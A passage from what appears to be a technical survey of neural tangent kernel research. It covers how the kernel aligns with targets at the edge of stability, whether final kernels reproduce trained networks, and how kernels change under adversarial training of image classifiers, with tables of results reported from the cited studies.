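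For Gaussian inputs with d coordinates and a target that depends on only one direction, they prove that about d log d examples are enough for the alignment to rise from order 1/√d at the start to a constant at the optimum. The result concerns the output layer's share of the tangent kernel. The training time their analysis guarantees grows exponentially with d, so the result describes the optimum better than the path a practical network takes to it.

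### The edge of stability

All these accounts treat training as a smooth flow or look only at its endpoint. Gradient descent takes finite steps, and the step size limits how large the kernel can become. The sharpness of the loss is the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights. With step size η, each step multiplies a small displacement along a Hessian eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, where λ is its eigenvalue. If η is 0.1 and λ is 21, the factor is −1.1, so the displacement changes sign at every step and grows. Gradient descent is therefore stable only if the sharpness stays below 2/η, which is 20 in this example.

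In many networks the sharpness rises during training until it reaches this limit, 2/η, and then hovers around it. This regime is called the edge of stability. Training doesn't diverge there because, once the sharpness exceeds 2/η, the weights oscillate along the sharpest direction, and higher-order terms turn the oscillation into a slow drift towards lower sharpness (*Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, 2026). In the related catapult phase, a large learning rate first drives the sharpness down, and the sharpness then rises back to 2/η (*The Origin of Edge of Stability*, 2026).

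For squared loss averaged over n points, the Hessian is close to J′J/n once the errors are small, and J′J has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the tangent kernel JJ′. The kernel's top eigenvalue therefore hovers near 2n/η. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025) studied how the kernel's eigenvectors change during this period in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel at the Edge of Stability*.

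They trained each network from the same starting weights at several learning rates and stopped each run at about the same training loss. Differences in alignment thus do not merely reflect how far the fit had progressed. The networks included:

- a two-layer linear network with 200 data points in 400 dimensions;
- a 4-layer fully connected network on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes;
- a small vision transformer on the same images.

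In all three, larger learning rates gave a higher final kernel-target alignment, and more of the target lay along the leading eigenvectors. Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in two convolutional networks and in a small language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews. The pattern also held for the fully connected network when they trained it on minibatches of 1,024 or 256 images.

Alignment rose mostly while the sharpness was falling. For the fully connected network at a learning rate of 0.1, Jiang and colleagues report these changes:

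| Training steps | Sharpness | Total change in alignment | Change per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72–75 | falls | 0.0086 | 0.0029 |
| 75–96 | rises | 0.0065 | 0.0003 |
| 96–102 | falls | 0.0287 | 0.0048 |
| 102–117 | rises | −0.0210 | −0.0014 |
| 117–120 | falls | 0.0195 | 0.0065 |

The sharpness fell during only 12 of these 48 steps. Alignment rose by a total of 0.057 over those 12 steps and fell by 0.015 over the other 36. In the vision transformer, alignment rose by 0.0002 to 0.0007 per step while the sharpness fell, and declined slightly while the sharpness rose.

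Part of this pattern could come from how the alignment score is calculated. The score divides by the size of the kernel, so it rises whenever an eigenvalue unrelated to the target shrinks. For example, suppose the target is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 5, an unrelated eigenvector has eigenvalue 10, and all other eigenvalues are zero. Lowering the 10 to 8 raises the score from 0.45 to 0.53, even though the kernel hasn't changed along the target. The shift of the target towards the leading eigenvectors is more informative, because it depends on the eigenvalues only through their order.

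### What the oscillation does to the kernel

The two-layer linear network makes the mechanism explicit. With small starting weights, its first layer soon becomes nearly rank one, as in silent alignment. The output weights then have size c, and a vector v, with one entry per data point, gives the hidden layer's response to the data. The outputs are cv. With the data points as the columns of X, the kernel is

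K = c²X′X + vv′.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the data kernel X′X has a few large, well-separated eigenvalues, the largest being λ₁. They also assume that the coefficients of the linear target function are spread evenly over the principal directions of the inputs. The sharpness is then close to c²λ₁/n, and training goes through a cycle of four phases:

1. The sharpness is below 2/η. Training follows gradient flow, and both c² and |v|² grow.
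2. The sharpness passes 2/η and keeps rising. The error starts to oscillate along the top eigenvector of X′X, more widely at each step.
3. The oscillation becomes so large that c² starts to shrink, but |v|² continues to grow.
4. The sharpness drops below 2/η and the oscillation dies down, after which the cycle can begin again.

The growth of |v|² in the third phase comes from a term proportional to η², which gradient flow lacks and earlier analyses had usually ignored. Over the third and fourth phases together, the ratio α = |v|²/c² increases. Since v is almost parallel to y at the beginning and end of this period, the kernel at those times is approximately

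K ≈ c²(X′X + αŷŷ′)

where ŷ is the target vector scaled to unit length. This is once more an initial kernel plus a multiple of yy′, up to overall scale. Shan and Bordelon set that multiple by hand through γ, but here the learning rate controls it.

When the network has fitted its targets, cv = y, so α = |y|²/c⁴. If the edge of stability holds c² near 2n/(ηλ₁), then α is proportional to η², and doubling the learning rate quadruples it. For example, suppose that X′X has eigenvalues 9 and 4, and the rest equal to 1. A target spread thinly over many directions has an eigenvalue of about 1 + α in the bracketed kernel. If α = 2.5, this eigenvalue ranks third, and doubling the learning rate raises α to 10 and moves it to first. Jiang and colleagues prove a general version of this reordering, and *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (2026) applies their result in its analysis of weight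 decay.

At the edge of stability, the step size caps the kernel's top eigenvalue, so a network cannot learn faster simply by enlarging its kernel. It can still learn the target faster if more of the target lies in eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues. A smaller step raises the cap and lets c² grow again, which may explain why Kopitkov and Indelman saw the target's share in the leading eigenvectors fall after each cut in the learning rate.

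The proof covers only linear networks and allows only one eigenvalue to become unstable. For a two-layer ReLU network, Jiang and colleagues defined a similar ratio from the eigenvalues of the two layers' kernels. This ratio jumped as the sharpness fell, but they did not prove that it must.

### Removing the pressure towards low sharpness

Jiang and colleagues also intervened to test whether falling sharpness causes alignment, since a match in timing cannot establish that. They used the central flow, a differential equation that follows the average path of gradient descent without its oscillations. It is gradient flow plus a penalty on sharpness, and the learning rate affects its path only through that penalty.

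Central flows at different learning rates reproduced the alignment of gradient descent, including the higher values at larger rates. In the 4-layer network, Jiang and colleagues then removed the penalty from the central flow at times 100, 300 and 500 and continued from each point for 100 units of time. Alignment was lower on each of these branches than on the central flow, and tests on convolutional networks gave the same result. The pressure towards low sharpness thus raises the alignment score, and the oscillations influence the score through their average effect. Because removing the penalty also lets the top eigenvalue grow, some of the difference could again come from the size of the kernel in the score's denominator.

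### When small steps leave the spectrum unchanged

Wang, Engel and colleagues (2023), in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, also found a threshold in the learning rate, without relying on the edge of stability. They studied networks whose width is comparable to the number of data points and input dimensions. Their main example has 2,000 noisy data points, 1,000 inputs and 1,500 hidden units, and its target depends mostly on one direction of the input. They trained it from the same starting weights in four ways and compared it with a lazy model that keeps the initial kernel:

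| Method | Learning rate | Kernel spectrum after training | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | 5 | unchanged | 0.364 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.1 | unchanged | 0.369 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 22 | one large outlier | 0.238 |
| Adam | 0.092 | many large eigenvalues | 0.211 |
| Lazy model | – | fixed | 0.319 |

In further runs with stochastic gradient descent, the outlier appeared only above a certain learning rate, and its eigenvector aligned with the training labels.

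Wang and colleagues prove that when full-batch gradient descent trains the hidden layer of a sufficiently wide network, the kernel's total change in Frobenius norm stays below a constant as the network and dataset grow together. This also bounds the sum of the squared changes in the n eigenvalues, so the average change shrinks to zero as n grows and the histogram of eigenvalues keeps its shape. They point out that the theorem does not rule out outliers, so a single eigenvalue could still move a long way. An unchanged histogram is therefore weak evidence of lazy training, because one eigenvector could turn towards the target with practically no visible effect on a histogram of 2,000 eigenvalues.

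Both studies link large steps to alignment, but their thresholds may differ. The outlier appeared in minibatch runs, where Jiang and colleagues note that the sharpness does not always settle at a predictable value.

### Alignment and test error

Shan and Bordelon measured the kernel only on training points and left open how it affects generalisation. Jiang and colleagues found that larger learning rates gave a lower test loss after the same training time (learning rate times steps). With larger learning rates, test loss also dropped more while the sharpness fell and the target moved to earlier eigenvectors. But the learning rate changed both the sharpness and the alignment, and either could have caused the improvement.

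They also point to a generalisation bound that shrinks with y′K⁻¹y, which fell as alignment rose. But that bound applies to a kernel fixed before training. If training adds γyy′ to the kernel, y′K⁻¹y drops from q to q/(1 + γq) for any labels, even random ones, so the drop is not evidence that the network will do well on new data.

In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the two networks with the strongest alignment had the lowest test errors, but they also differed from the others in learning rate or optimiser. *Catapults in SGD* (2023) reports that networks with more catapults, seen as spikes in the training loss, had lower test errors and stronger alignment. However, it measures alignment on a matrix built from the gradients of the output with respect to the inputs, rather than on the tangent kernel. In the two-layer linear network, Jiang and colleagues found that the tangent kernel's alignment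 jumped at the edge of stability, while the input-gradient matrix's alignment hardly rose.

The clearest evidence that a changing kernel can do harm comes from Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard's *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021). They relabelled CIFAR-10 images with the signs of the initial kernel's eigenfunctions, then trained several networks on each set of labels, together with linearised copies whose kernels stayed fixed. Eigenfunctions with smaller eigenvalues were harder for both kinds of model to learn, but the linearised copies were much more accurate on held-out images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attribute the networks' overfitting mainly to the change in their kernels, which sped up the fit to the training labels. On tasks where a linear rule separated two classes, the networks did better than their linearised copies. None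 of these experiments changed the alignment while holding the learning rate, optimiser and target fixed, so we cannot conclude from them that higher alignment by itself lowers test error.

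## Whether the trained network's kernel reproduces the network

Networks that start from small weights and train on whitened data end close to final-kernel regression, because their kernels settle before their outputs grow. Most networks meet neither condition. The conjecture that final-kernel regression still approximates the trained network outside lazy training is often called the empirical NTK hypothesis. According to *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK*, researchers have confirmed it in some cases but don't yet know in general when it holds.

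In symbols, the conjecture is

f(x) ≈ k(x)′K⁻¹y

where K is the final kernel on the training points and k(x) lists its entries between x and those points. For a lazy network, the formula comes from adding up the steps of gradient descent. A fixed kernel multiplies the error by the same matrix, I − ηK, at every step of size η, so the total change is a geometric series whose sum contains K⁻¹. As Lin points out, this derivation drops every term beyond the first order in the weights, which is not justified in rich training. The hypothesis extrapolates the formula to networks where its proof fails.

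The hypothesis matters for interpreting eigenfunctions because regression with K builds its prediction only from K's eigenfunctions. If the network is far from that regression, its function may contain patterns it learned under earlier kernels, and the top eigenvectors may not describe it. The output layer still provides a weaker link between the function and the top eigenvectors, because the outputs can have only small components along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues unless the output weights are large. Lin's proposal does not depend on the hypothesis, since eigenvectors could match recognisable properties of the inputs even if regression with the kernel predicted the outputs badly.

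Evidence for the hypothesis can support claims of very different strength. Regression with the final kernel might match the network's test accuracy or its output on each input, or the kernel's eigenfunctions might show why the network gives that output. Most published tests compare accuracy.

### When a few eigenvectors carry the prediction

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) splits the prediction of a lazy network into one term per eigenvector, and the same algebra applies to the final kernel. For eigenvectors uⱼ of unit length with eigenvalues λⱼ,

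f(x) = Σ (uⱼ·y) φⱼ(x), with φⱼ(x) = k(x)′uⱼ / λⱼ

where φⱼ is the eigenfunction that extends uⱼ to new inputs. It is tempting to keep only the first few terms. Trained kernels usually have steep spectra, so a few eigenvectors make up most of the kernel, and one might expect them to make up most of the prediction too.

That last step can fail because φⱼ equals uⱼ on the training points whatever its eigenvalue, so the size of each term depends only on uⱼ·y. A complete fit therefore includes a target component in full even if its eigenvalue is 0.001. The eigenvalue matters only if the fit is incomplete. Stopping training at time t multiplies each term by 1 − exp(−λⱼt), and ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, multiplies it by λⱼ/(λⱼ + r), where r is the strength of the penalty. With r = 0.1, the ridge factor is 0.99 for an eigenvalue of 10 and 0.01 for an eigenvalue of 0.001.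 *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) uses ridge regression on a trained kernel with most of its spectral weight in a few leading directions, which suits truncation.

Without early stopping or a penalty, truncation works only if the target itself lies mostly in the top eigenspace. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured this in three networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the ten classes merged into two groups of five. They projected 12,000 training labels onto the kernel's top 50 eigenvectors and divided the length of the projection by the length of the whole label vector. Squaring that ratio gives the share of the squared length:

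| Network | Length ratio at start | Length ratio at end | Share of squared length at end | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 26.0% | 63.6% | 40% | 67.6% |
| LeNet (a small convolutional network) | 25.8% | 83.0% | 69% | 75.0% |
| ResNet18 | 22.7% | 96.7% | 94% | 81.4% |

In the ResNet18, the top 50 of 12,000 eigenvectors nearly reproduce the training labels, but in the fully connected network, 60% of the label vector's squared length lies outside the top 50. A regression that used only those 50 would therefore give a substantially different function for the fully connected network.

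The top eigenvector can account for a high share of the labels' squared length and still be useless for understanding the cases of interest. Suppose that 1,000 images have labels of +1 or −1, and that the top eigenvector matches the labels on all but the ten images of interest, where it has the opposite sign. It still accounts for 96% of the labels' squared length.

Canatar and Pehlevan (2022) relate this share to test error in *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They use the term cumulative power for the fraction of the target's squared length in the first k eigenfunctions. Suppose the eigenvalues drop sharply after the kth, and there are enough training examples to learn the first k eigenfunctions but not the rest. Then the generalisation error of kernel regression, divided by the target's squared length, is about one minus the cumulative power.

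### Test accuracy

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) tested accuracy most directly, in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. They trained a small convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5M, computed its final kernel and fitted that kernel from scratch to the same training images. The kernel's test error was very close to the network's across training sets of different sizes.

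The kernel regression has to be fitted from scratch, because a linearised model that started from the trained network would match it trivially. Vyas and colleagues also fitted the final kernel to an equal number of images that the network had not trained on, and got similar errors. The match therefore does not depend on the kernel having adapted to the images used in the regression.

They then asked whether one trained kernel could stand in for the network at every size of training set. Test error fell roughly as a power of the number of training images, and the exponent determines how much a tenfold increase in data helps:

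| Model | Exponent | Error left after a tenfold increase in data |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 49% |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 61% |
| Initial kernel | 0.185 | 65% |
| Final kernel of a network trained on 16,000 images | 0.103 | 79% |
| Final kernel of a network trained on 64,000 images | 0.097 | 80% |

The trained kernel from 64,000 images was more accurate than the one from 16,000, despite its slightly lower exponent, so the low exponents of these two kernels do not mean that they are poor. A trained kernel already contains much of what its network learned, so it probably does well with few images and improves less with more. The network's curve is steeper because a network trained on more data also ends with a better kernel. When Vyas and colleagues fitted kernels to just 500 images, the results kept improving as the networks that supplied the kernels were trained on more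 data, up to about a million images. The top eigenvectors are therefore specific to a particular network and its training set, and may change if the same architecture is trained on more data.

Vyas and colleagues also took kernels from different moments of one run and fitted each to all 64,000 training images. Test error was nearly the same for all kernels from the first 140 batches, about half an epoch. For later kernels, it fell along a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes until the experiment ended at 32 epochs. On ordinary axes, such a line looks like a fast phase followed by a slow one, so the result is compatible with Fort and colleagues' measurements. But it is evidence that the kernel keeps improving after the first few epochs.

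Schwab, Kelly and colleagues (2025) report in *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE* that a trained network's kernel often matches or outperforms the network itself. They infer that gradient descent implicitly optimises the kernel, and propose training the kernel explicitly to lower its generalisation error.

### A kernel that learns to overfit

When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the initial kernel's eigenfunctions as labels, the networks were less accurate than their linearised copies, so these experiments test the hypothesis in a setting where the network does badly. The initial kernel's eigenvalues ranked the tasks by difficulty. When the eigenvalue was smaller, the networks were less accurate and took more steps to fit the labels, and their weights moved further. The trend in accuracy also appeared with Adam.

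The size and direction of the gap between networks and their linearised copies depended on the task. On MNIST, the accuracy curves of LeNet and its linearised copy crossed at about the 500th eigenfunction. On the two-group CIFAR-10 task, some networks did much better than their linearised copies, mostly when the training set was large.

To find out whether the change in the kernel caused the overfitting, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained three models on the 400th eigenfunction:

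- a ResNet18;
- its linearisation at the initial weights;
- a linear model that used the trained ResNet18's tangent features, without its outputs as a starting point.

The model with the final kernel fitted the training labels much faster than the one with the initial kernel, but its test accuracy was much lower and similar to the network's. Since the two linear models differed mainly in their kernels, this is good evidence that the change in the kernel caused the overfitting. Among linear models that used kernels from successive epochs of the network's training, accuracy fell within the first few epochs.

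This result supports the empirical NTK hypothesis, because the final kernel reproduced both the network's poor accuracy and its fast fit. However, the experiment does not show how often a changing kernel does harm. The labels for both the training and test images came from the initial kernel, so the task favoured that kernel by construction.

The labels were also more complex than a single eigenfunction. They were the signs of one, and their cosine with it was about 0.78, so about 39% of their squared length lay along other eigenfunctions. Some of these may have had small eigenvalues, which would make the part of the labels along them slow to learn.

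After LeNet had trained on the 500th eigenfunction, the kernel's alignment with that target had increased far more than its alignment with any other eigenfunction among the first 1,000. The other alignments had also grown but had hardly changed relative to one another, so the main new pattern in the kernel was the target.

### Individual outputs

Two models can have the same accuracy and still disagree about many inputs. If two classifiers each mislabel 10% of the images in a two-class task, they can disagree on up to 20% of the images. Schwab and colleagues often found that a kernel did better than its network, and in those cases the two must disagree on some inputs.

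In *Properties of the After Kernel*, Long (2021) studied the final kernels of standard networks on two-class tasks from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Vyas and colleagues cite this work as earlier evidence that a final kernel, fitted to the same training data, is about as accurate as its network. Long also draws on a stronger result by Lyu and Li, which implies that under certain conditions the network is equivalent to a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates the classes by the widest possible margin.

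The argument starts from how the output scales with the weights. Take a network with L layers in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L, such as a ReLU network without biases. Differentiating with respect to c at c = 1 gives

L f(x) = θ·∇f(x)

where θ is the vector of weights and ∇f(x) the tangent features of x. The output is therefore an exact linear function of the network's own tangent features.

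Now suppose that the network trains with the logistic loss, which never quite reaches zero, and continues after it has classified every training point correctly. The weights keep growing, and their direction approaches a solution, at least locally, of a margin problem: find the smallest weights for which yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 at every training point. At such a solution, up to overall scale, θ = Σ αᵢyᵢ∇f(xᵢ), where the coefficients αᵢ are nonnegative and are zero for points beyond the margin. Substituting this into the equation above gives

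f(x) = (1/L) Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ).

This is the SVM for the final kernel, so in the limit the network and the SVM agree on every input. In the earlier example with one training point, the output still depended partly on the old kernel because squared-loss training stopped once the point was fitted. Here training never stops, and the updates made when the kernel is close to its final form eventually outweigh the early ones. However, the weights grow very slowly, so a real run may end far from the limit. Networks with biases or normalisation layers generally lack the scaling property that the argument needs.

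For squared loss, the best evidence on individual outputs comes from Atanasov and colleagues. They found that, for networks with small initial weights, the kernel's predictions closely matched the network's outputs on whitened images. The match was worse on unwhitened images, which are more common.

Testing individual outputs in large classifiers requires a lot of memory, since the full kernel on CIFAR-10 takes more than 1.8 terabytes. Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, replace it with the kernel of a single output, the sum of the ten class outputs divided by √10, which takes about 18 gigabytes. They prove that, at the start of training, the relative difference between the two kernels is smaller for wider networks, shrinking in proportion to 1/√width.

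During training, the two kernels became less similar in size and spectrum. Yet by epoch 50, the regressions that Mohamadi and colleagues based on them gave almost the same predictions, which they found surprising. This may be because their regression formula takes the network's current outputs and adds a correction calculated from the remaining training errors. Once the network fits its training data, the correction vanishes for any kernel, and both regressions return the network's own outputs. If this is the reason, the agreement is not evidence that the approximate kernel preserves what matters in the full one, or that either kernel reproduces the network.

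The kernel that takes less compute also has only one entry for each pair of images, so its eigenvectors cannot show how the network treats classes differently, even where the kernel's predictions are good.

### Reasons for the outputs

Even if regression with the final kernel matched the network on every input, that match would not determine the kernel's eigenvectors, because different kernels can give identical predictions. In LeJeune and Alemohammad's model, adding a multiple of g(x)g(x̃) to the kernel, where g is the regression's solution, left every prediction unchanged. A large enough multiple makes g the top eigenfunction, regardless of the original kernel.

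In the extreme case of a kernel that fits its task perfectly, the kernel for a single-output target function g is g(x)g(x̃), which becomes yy′ on the training points. Its only eigenfunction with a nonzero eigenvalue is g, so keeping just that eigenfunction loses nothing, and regression recovers g from a single training point where g is not zero. But because this eigenfunction is the target itself, it contains no information about the steps a network might take to compute the target.

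Some trained kernels come close to this ideal. Canatar and Pehlevan trained a network with four hidden layers of 200 units on 10,000 MNIST digits, to nearly 95% test accuracy. They averaged the network's kernel over the ten classes and compared it with the ideal kernel summed over the classes, which has ten nonzero eigenvalues. The network's kernel steadily approached the ideal kernel and took on its low-rank structure, mostly through the output layer's contribution. In such a network, the top eigenfunctions describe the network's outputs, and any trace of intermediate steps has to come from lower eigenvectors or from the kernels of individual layers.

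Strong alignment does not guarantee good predictions on new images either. Canatar and Pehlevan also trained 36 versions of an 11-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, all with more than 95% training accuracy. In one, the last two layers aligned almost perfectly with the training labels, meaning that they grouped the training images by class, but its test accuracy was only 75.2%, compared with 94.7% for the best network. Alignment here was measured on the kernels of hidden activations, which are only part of the tangent kernel.

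Conversely, a fixed kernel can produce behaviour that one might attribute to learned features. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, studied in-context learning, where a model infers a task from examples in its input. Each input contained several pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) that followed one linear rule, plus a final x whose y the model had to predict. The rules in the training data came from a fixed pool, which held 16 rules in one case. A model can memorise the pool and assume that every input follows one of those rules, or it can generalise by fitting a new rule to the given pairs.

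As the amount of data grew, kernel regression with a fixed kernel first learned the average rule, then came close to the generalising solution, and then moved towards memorising the pool. Its error on unseen rules fell and then rose. In-context learning on this task is therefore not evidence that a model's features have changed, though Turnbull and Simon note that feature learning makes it more efficient. They also trained transformers on the task and substantially delayed memorisation by removing the higher-order statistics of the training rules, as the kernel theory suggested.

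These kernels did not come from trained networks, so the study does not test the empirical NTK hypothesis, but it does give a clear case where truncation changes the behaviour a kernel describes. The generalising solution is approximately the memorising solution without its higher-degree polynomial components, which have small eigenvalues. If a kernel machine had memorised the pool, its top eigenfunctions alone would describe a model that could handle new rules, and would leave out the memorisation.

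## Kernel eigenvectors as images under adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a network on inputs perturbed to raise its loss. For images, each training step shifts every pixel by at most a small amount ε to make the current network do worse, then updates the weights using the altered image and its original label.

Adversarial training aims to protect a network against adversarial examples, which are images that a classifier gets wrong because of changes a person would barely notice. To find out which parts of a prediction these attacks exploit, *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (Tsilivis and Kempe, 2022) splits the prediction into one component per kernel eigenvector and draws each component as an image.

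### Drawing a component

They start from kernel regression that fits the training labels completely, whose prediction is a sum of one term per eigenvector:

f(x) = Σ fᵢ(x), with fᵢ(x) = (uᵢ·y) φᵢ(x)

where y is the label vector and φᵢ is the eigenfunction that extends the eigenvector uᵢ to new inputs. The gradient of fᵢ at one photograph has one number per pixel and colour channel, so it forms a picture. The picture shows which pixels the component responds to and in which direction.

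The components' gradients add up to the gradient of the prediction f. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, the best one-step attack moves the image x to x − yε sign(∇f(x)), where y is now the label of x and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. The attack uses only the sign of the total gradient at each pixel, so it is not the sum of the attacks on the separate components. If three components have gradients of 3, −1 and −1 at some pixel, the total is 1, and the attack uses the sign of the first component's gradient even though the other two have the opposite sign.

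Tsilivis and Kempe give each component two scores. Its usefulness is the share of held-out images that the component alone classifies correctly, so with two balanced classes a useful component scores above 0.5. Its robustness is the same share after a one-step attack aimed at that component. Neither score depends on the component's size, so a component can count as useful while contributing very little to the prediction.

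The pictures come from seven kernels, drawn from fully connected and convolutional architectures, applied to CIFAR-10 photographs of cars and aeroplanes. The first five components looked fairly similar across all seven kernels. The fourth seemed to represent an image's dominant colour and the fifth its horizontal edges. Components with large eigenvalues tended to be robust. Many components with smaller eigenvalues predicted the class well above chance but failed under attack, and their pictures look like random noise to a person.

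These were infinite-width kernels, which depend only on the architecture and the inputs. The labels enter the components only through the factor uᵢ·y. The pictures therefore show what a lazy network would use, and they describe such networks well. Attacks computed from the kernel alone reduced the accuracy of wide two-layer networks about as much as attacks computed from the networks themselves, and eventually reduced it to zero.

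The initial kernel fails as a guide to networks trained in the rich regime. In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022) computed attacks from the initial kernel of a ResNet-18 and found that they did not transfer to the trained network at all. Learning anything about such a network from its kernel's eigenvectors requires following that kernel through training.

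### How the kernel changes

Tsilivis and Kempe trained a 6-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at a constant learning rate, once normally and once adversarially, with perturbations of up to ε = 8/255 (about 3%) of the brightness range. In both runs the kernel rotated quickly at first and then more slowly, as Fort and colleagues had found for standard training. Under adversarial training it rotated further from its starting point but slowed much earlier, and after a few epochs it had almost stopped rotating and growing. In the standard run the kernel kept growing until its norm was orders of magnitude larger than in the adversarial run.

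They also tracked the top 20 eigenvectors' share of the kernel's sum of squared eigenvalues. This share rose higher under adversarial training than under standard training and stayed higher. The top eigenspace also rotated more. They conclude that the kernel acquires new robust features while giving robust features more weight.

That conclusion assumes that the top components of the adversarially trained networks are also robust, which they did not test. Their evidence that top components are robust comes from the infinite-width kernels. On MNIST, when they trained against a single-step attack, the top eigenvectors' share fell below its level in standard training, which fits their account. They suggest a link to catastrophic overfitting, in which networks trained against single-step attacks suddenly lose their robustness to stronger ones.

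Loo and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs, mostly with ε = 4/255. They computed the kernel on 500 training images and measured its velocity, its distance from the final kernel, its effective rank and its specialisation by class, as defined by Shan and Bordelon. Like Tsilivis and Kempe, they found that adversarial training quickly leads to a different kernel. Their results give less support to the claim that this kernel settles much sooner than the one from standard training, because both kernels were close to their final form within about 30 epochs. The adversarial kernel took longer to settle when ε was raised to 8/255.

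In a third set of runs, Loo and colleagues switched from standard to adversarial training at epoch 50. Kernel velocity rose at the switch, but only slightly compared with its values in the first epochs. They infer that the standard kernel is much closer to the adversarial kernel than to the initial kernel. Specialisation was lower under adversarial training, which they take as a sign that the classes share more features.

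Tsilivis and Kempe found the adversarial kernel more concentrated in its top eigenvectors, while Loo and colleagues found that it had a higher effective rank, meaning its spectrum was more spread out. Both results could hold even for the same pair of kernels, although the papers used different networks and samples. Suppose one kernel has 40 eigenvalues of 1, and another has one eigenvalue of 20 and 200 eigenvalues of 0.2, with all others zero. The top 20 eigenvectors hold 50% of the squared total in the first kernel and 98% in the second, yet the effective rank is 40 in the first and about 65 in the second. Squaring makes the many small eigenvalues contribute very little to the total, but they still add substantially to the effective rank.

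### A second phase after the learning rate drops

*Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) tracks the kernels of ResNet-18s over 200 epochs of standard training and several forms of adversarial training, with the learning rate cut tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. In every case the kernel changed rapidly for about ten epochs, stayed nearly constant until epoch 100, and then changed sharply again once the learning rate fell. Tsilivis and Kempe used a constant learning rate, which could not have produced this late phase, so their finding that the kernel settles early may not carry over to the schedules practitioners use.

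Up to epoch 100, the kernel's effective rank was higher under adversarial training than under standard training, as Loo and colleagues reported. After that, standard training and two forms of adversarial training had similar ranks, while TE, a variant of adversarial training that avoids overfitting to the perturbed training images, had the lowest. Li and colleagues conclude that effective rank does not indicate robustness.

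They also disagree with Loo and colleagues about when the kernels part. Measured by their distance from the TE network's kernel, the kernels from different training methods were nearly the same until the learning rate fell, and very different after it. If so, perturbed images should matter little in the first half of training. Li and colleagues tested this by training on ordinary images first and switching to TE later. They then measured accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks:

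| Start of adversarial training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the beginning | 81.9% | 50.5% | 18,000 |
| Epoch 100 | 81.2% | 49.0% | 11,500 |
| Epoch 140 | 81.4% | 47.2% | 8,900 |
| Epoch 160 | 78.3% | 43.2% | 7,600 |

Training for a hundred epochs without any perturbed images lowered robust accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. Standard training therefore also produces most of whatever the early kernel contributes to robustness.

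### Training on a frozen kernel

Loo and colleagues used Fort and colleagues' linearised restart but left out the network's output at the restart, to separate what the kernel contributes from what the network has already learned. The linear model therefore initially outputs zero for every input, and only the kernel carries over from the first stage. They trained this model for another 100 epochs.

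These are their results on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. The accuracy under attack is for a multi-step attack with ε = 4/255.

| Frozen kernel | Second-stage images | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | ordinary | 34.1% | 0.0% |
| Initial | perturbed | 10.5% | 6.3% |
| After standard training | ordinary | 85.1% | 41.4% |
| After standard training | perturbed | 84.9% | 76.2% |
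| After adversarial training | ordinary | 79.7% | 55.5% |
| After adversarial training | perturbed | 81.2% | 57.5% |
| None (normal adversarial training) | perturbed | 81.6% | 51.8% |

The adversarially trained kernel gave a robust classifier even though the second stage used only ordinary images. The kernel from standard training also gave 41.4% accuracy under attack, although the network it came from had almost no robust accuracy. Loo and colleagues argue that the network had fitted most of its data by about epoch 30, using earlier and less robust kernels, so the later kernel hardly affected its outputs. A network and a model built on its final kernel can therefore behave very differently on individual inputs.

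The size of the effect is less certain, because the attack was designed for ordinary networks and Loo and colleagues warn that it is unproven against linearised ones. Some of the apparent robustness may only mean that the attack works badly on linearised networks. In one control, they started from a network adversarially trained for ten epochs, and the frozen-kernel model reached 62.1% accuracy under attack. When they instead let the kernel move, at a very low learning rate, accuracy under attack was only 45.0%, even though accuracy on ordinary images was practically unchanged and the kernel ended at a distance of only 0.014 from its starting point. Either robustness depends on kernel changes that barely affect kernel distance, or the attack is weaker against frozen features.

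### Pictures of trained kernels

Loo and colleagues also drew eigenvectors, but with a method that doesn't need a starting photograph. An eigenvector u corresponds to the direction J′u in weight space. They adjusted the pixels of an image until its tangent features pointed as closely as possible along this direction, then made a second image whose tangent features pointed the opposite way. They did this for the top four eigenvectors of the kernel on 500 images, using the network's output for the class "dog". Other outputs gave very similar pictures.

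The images from the initial kernel looked like pure noise. Those from the standard kernel contained something like the edges of objects but were mostly uninterpretable. The images from the adversarially trained kernel clearly belonged to recognisable classes. Researchers already knew that images optimised to raise a robust network's class scores look realistic. These pictures suggest that this realism comes from the tangent features themselves and not only from how the network combines them.

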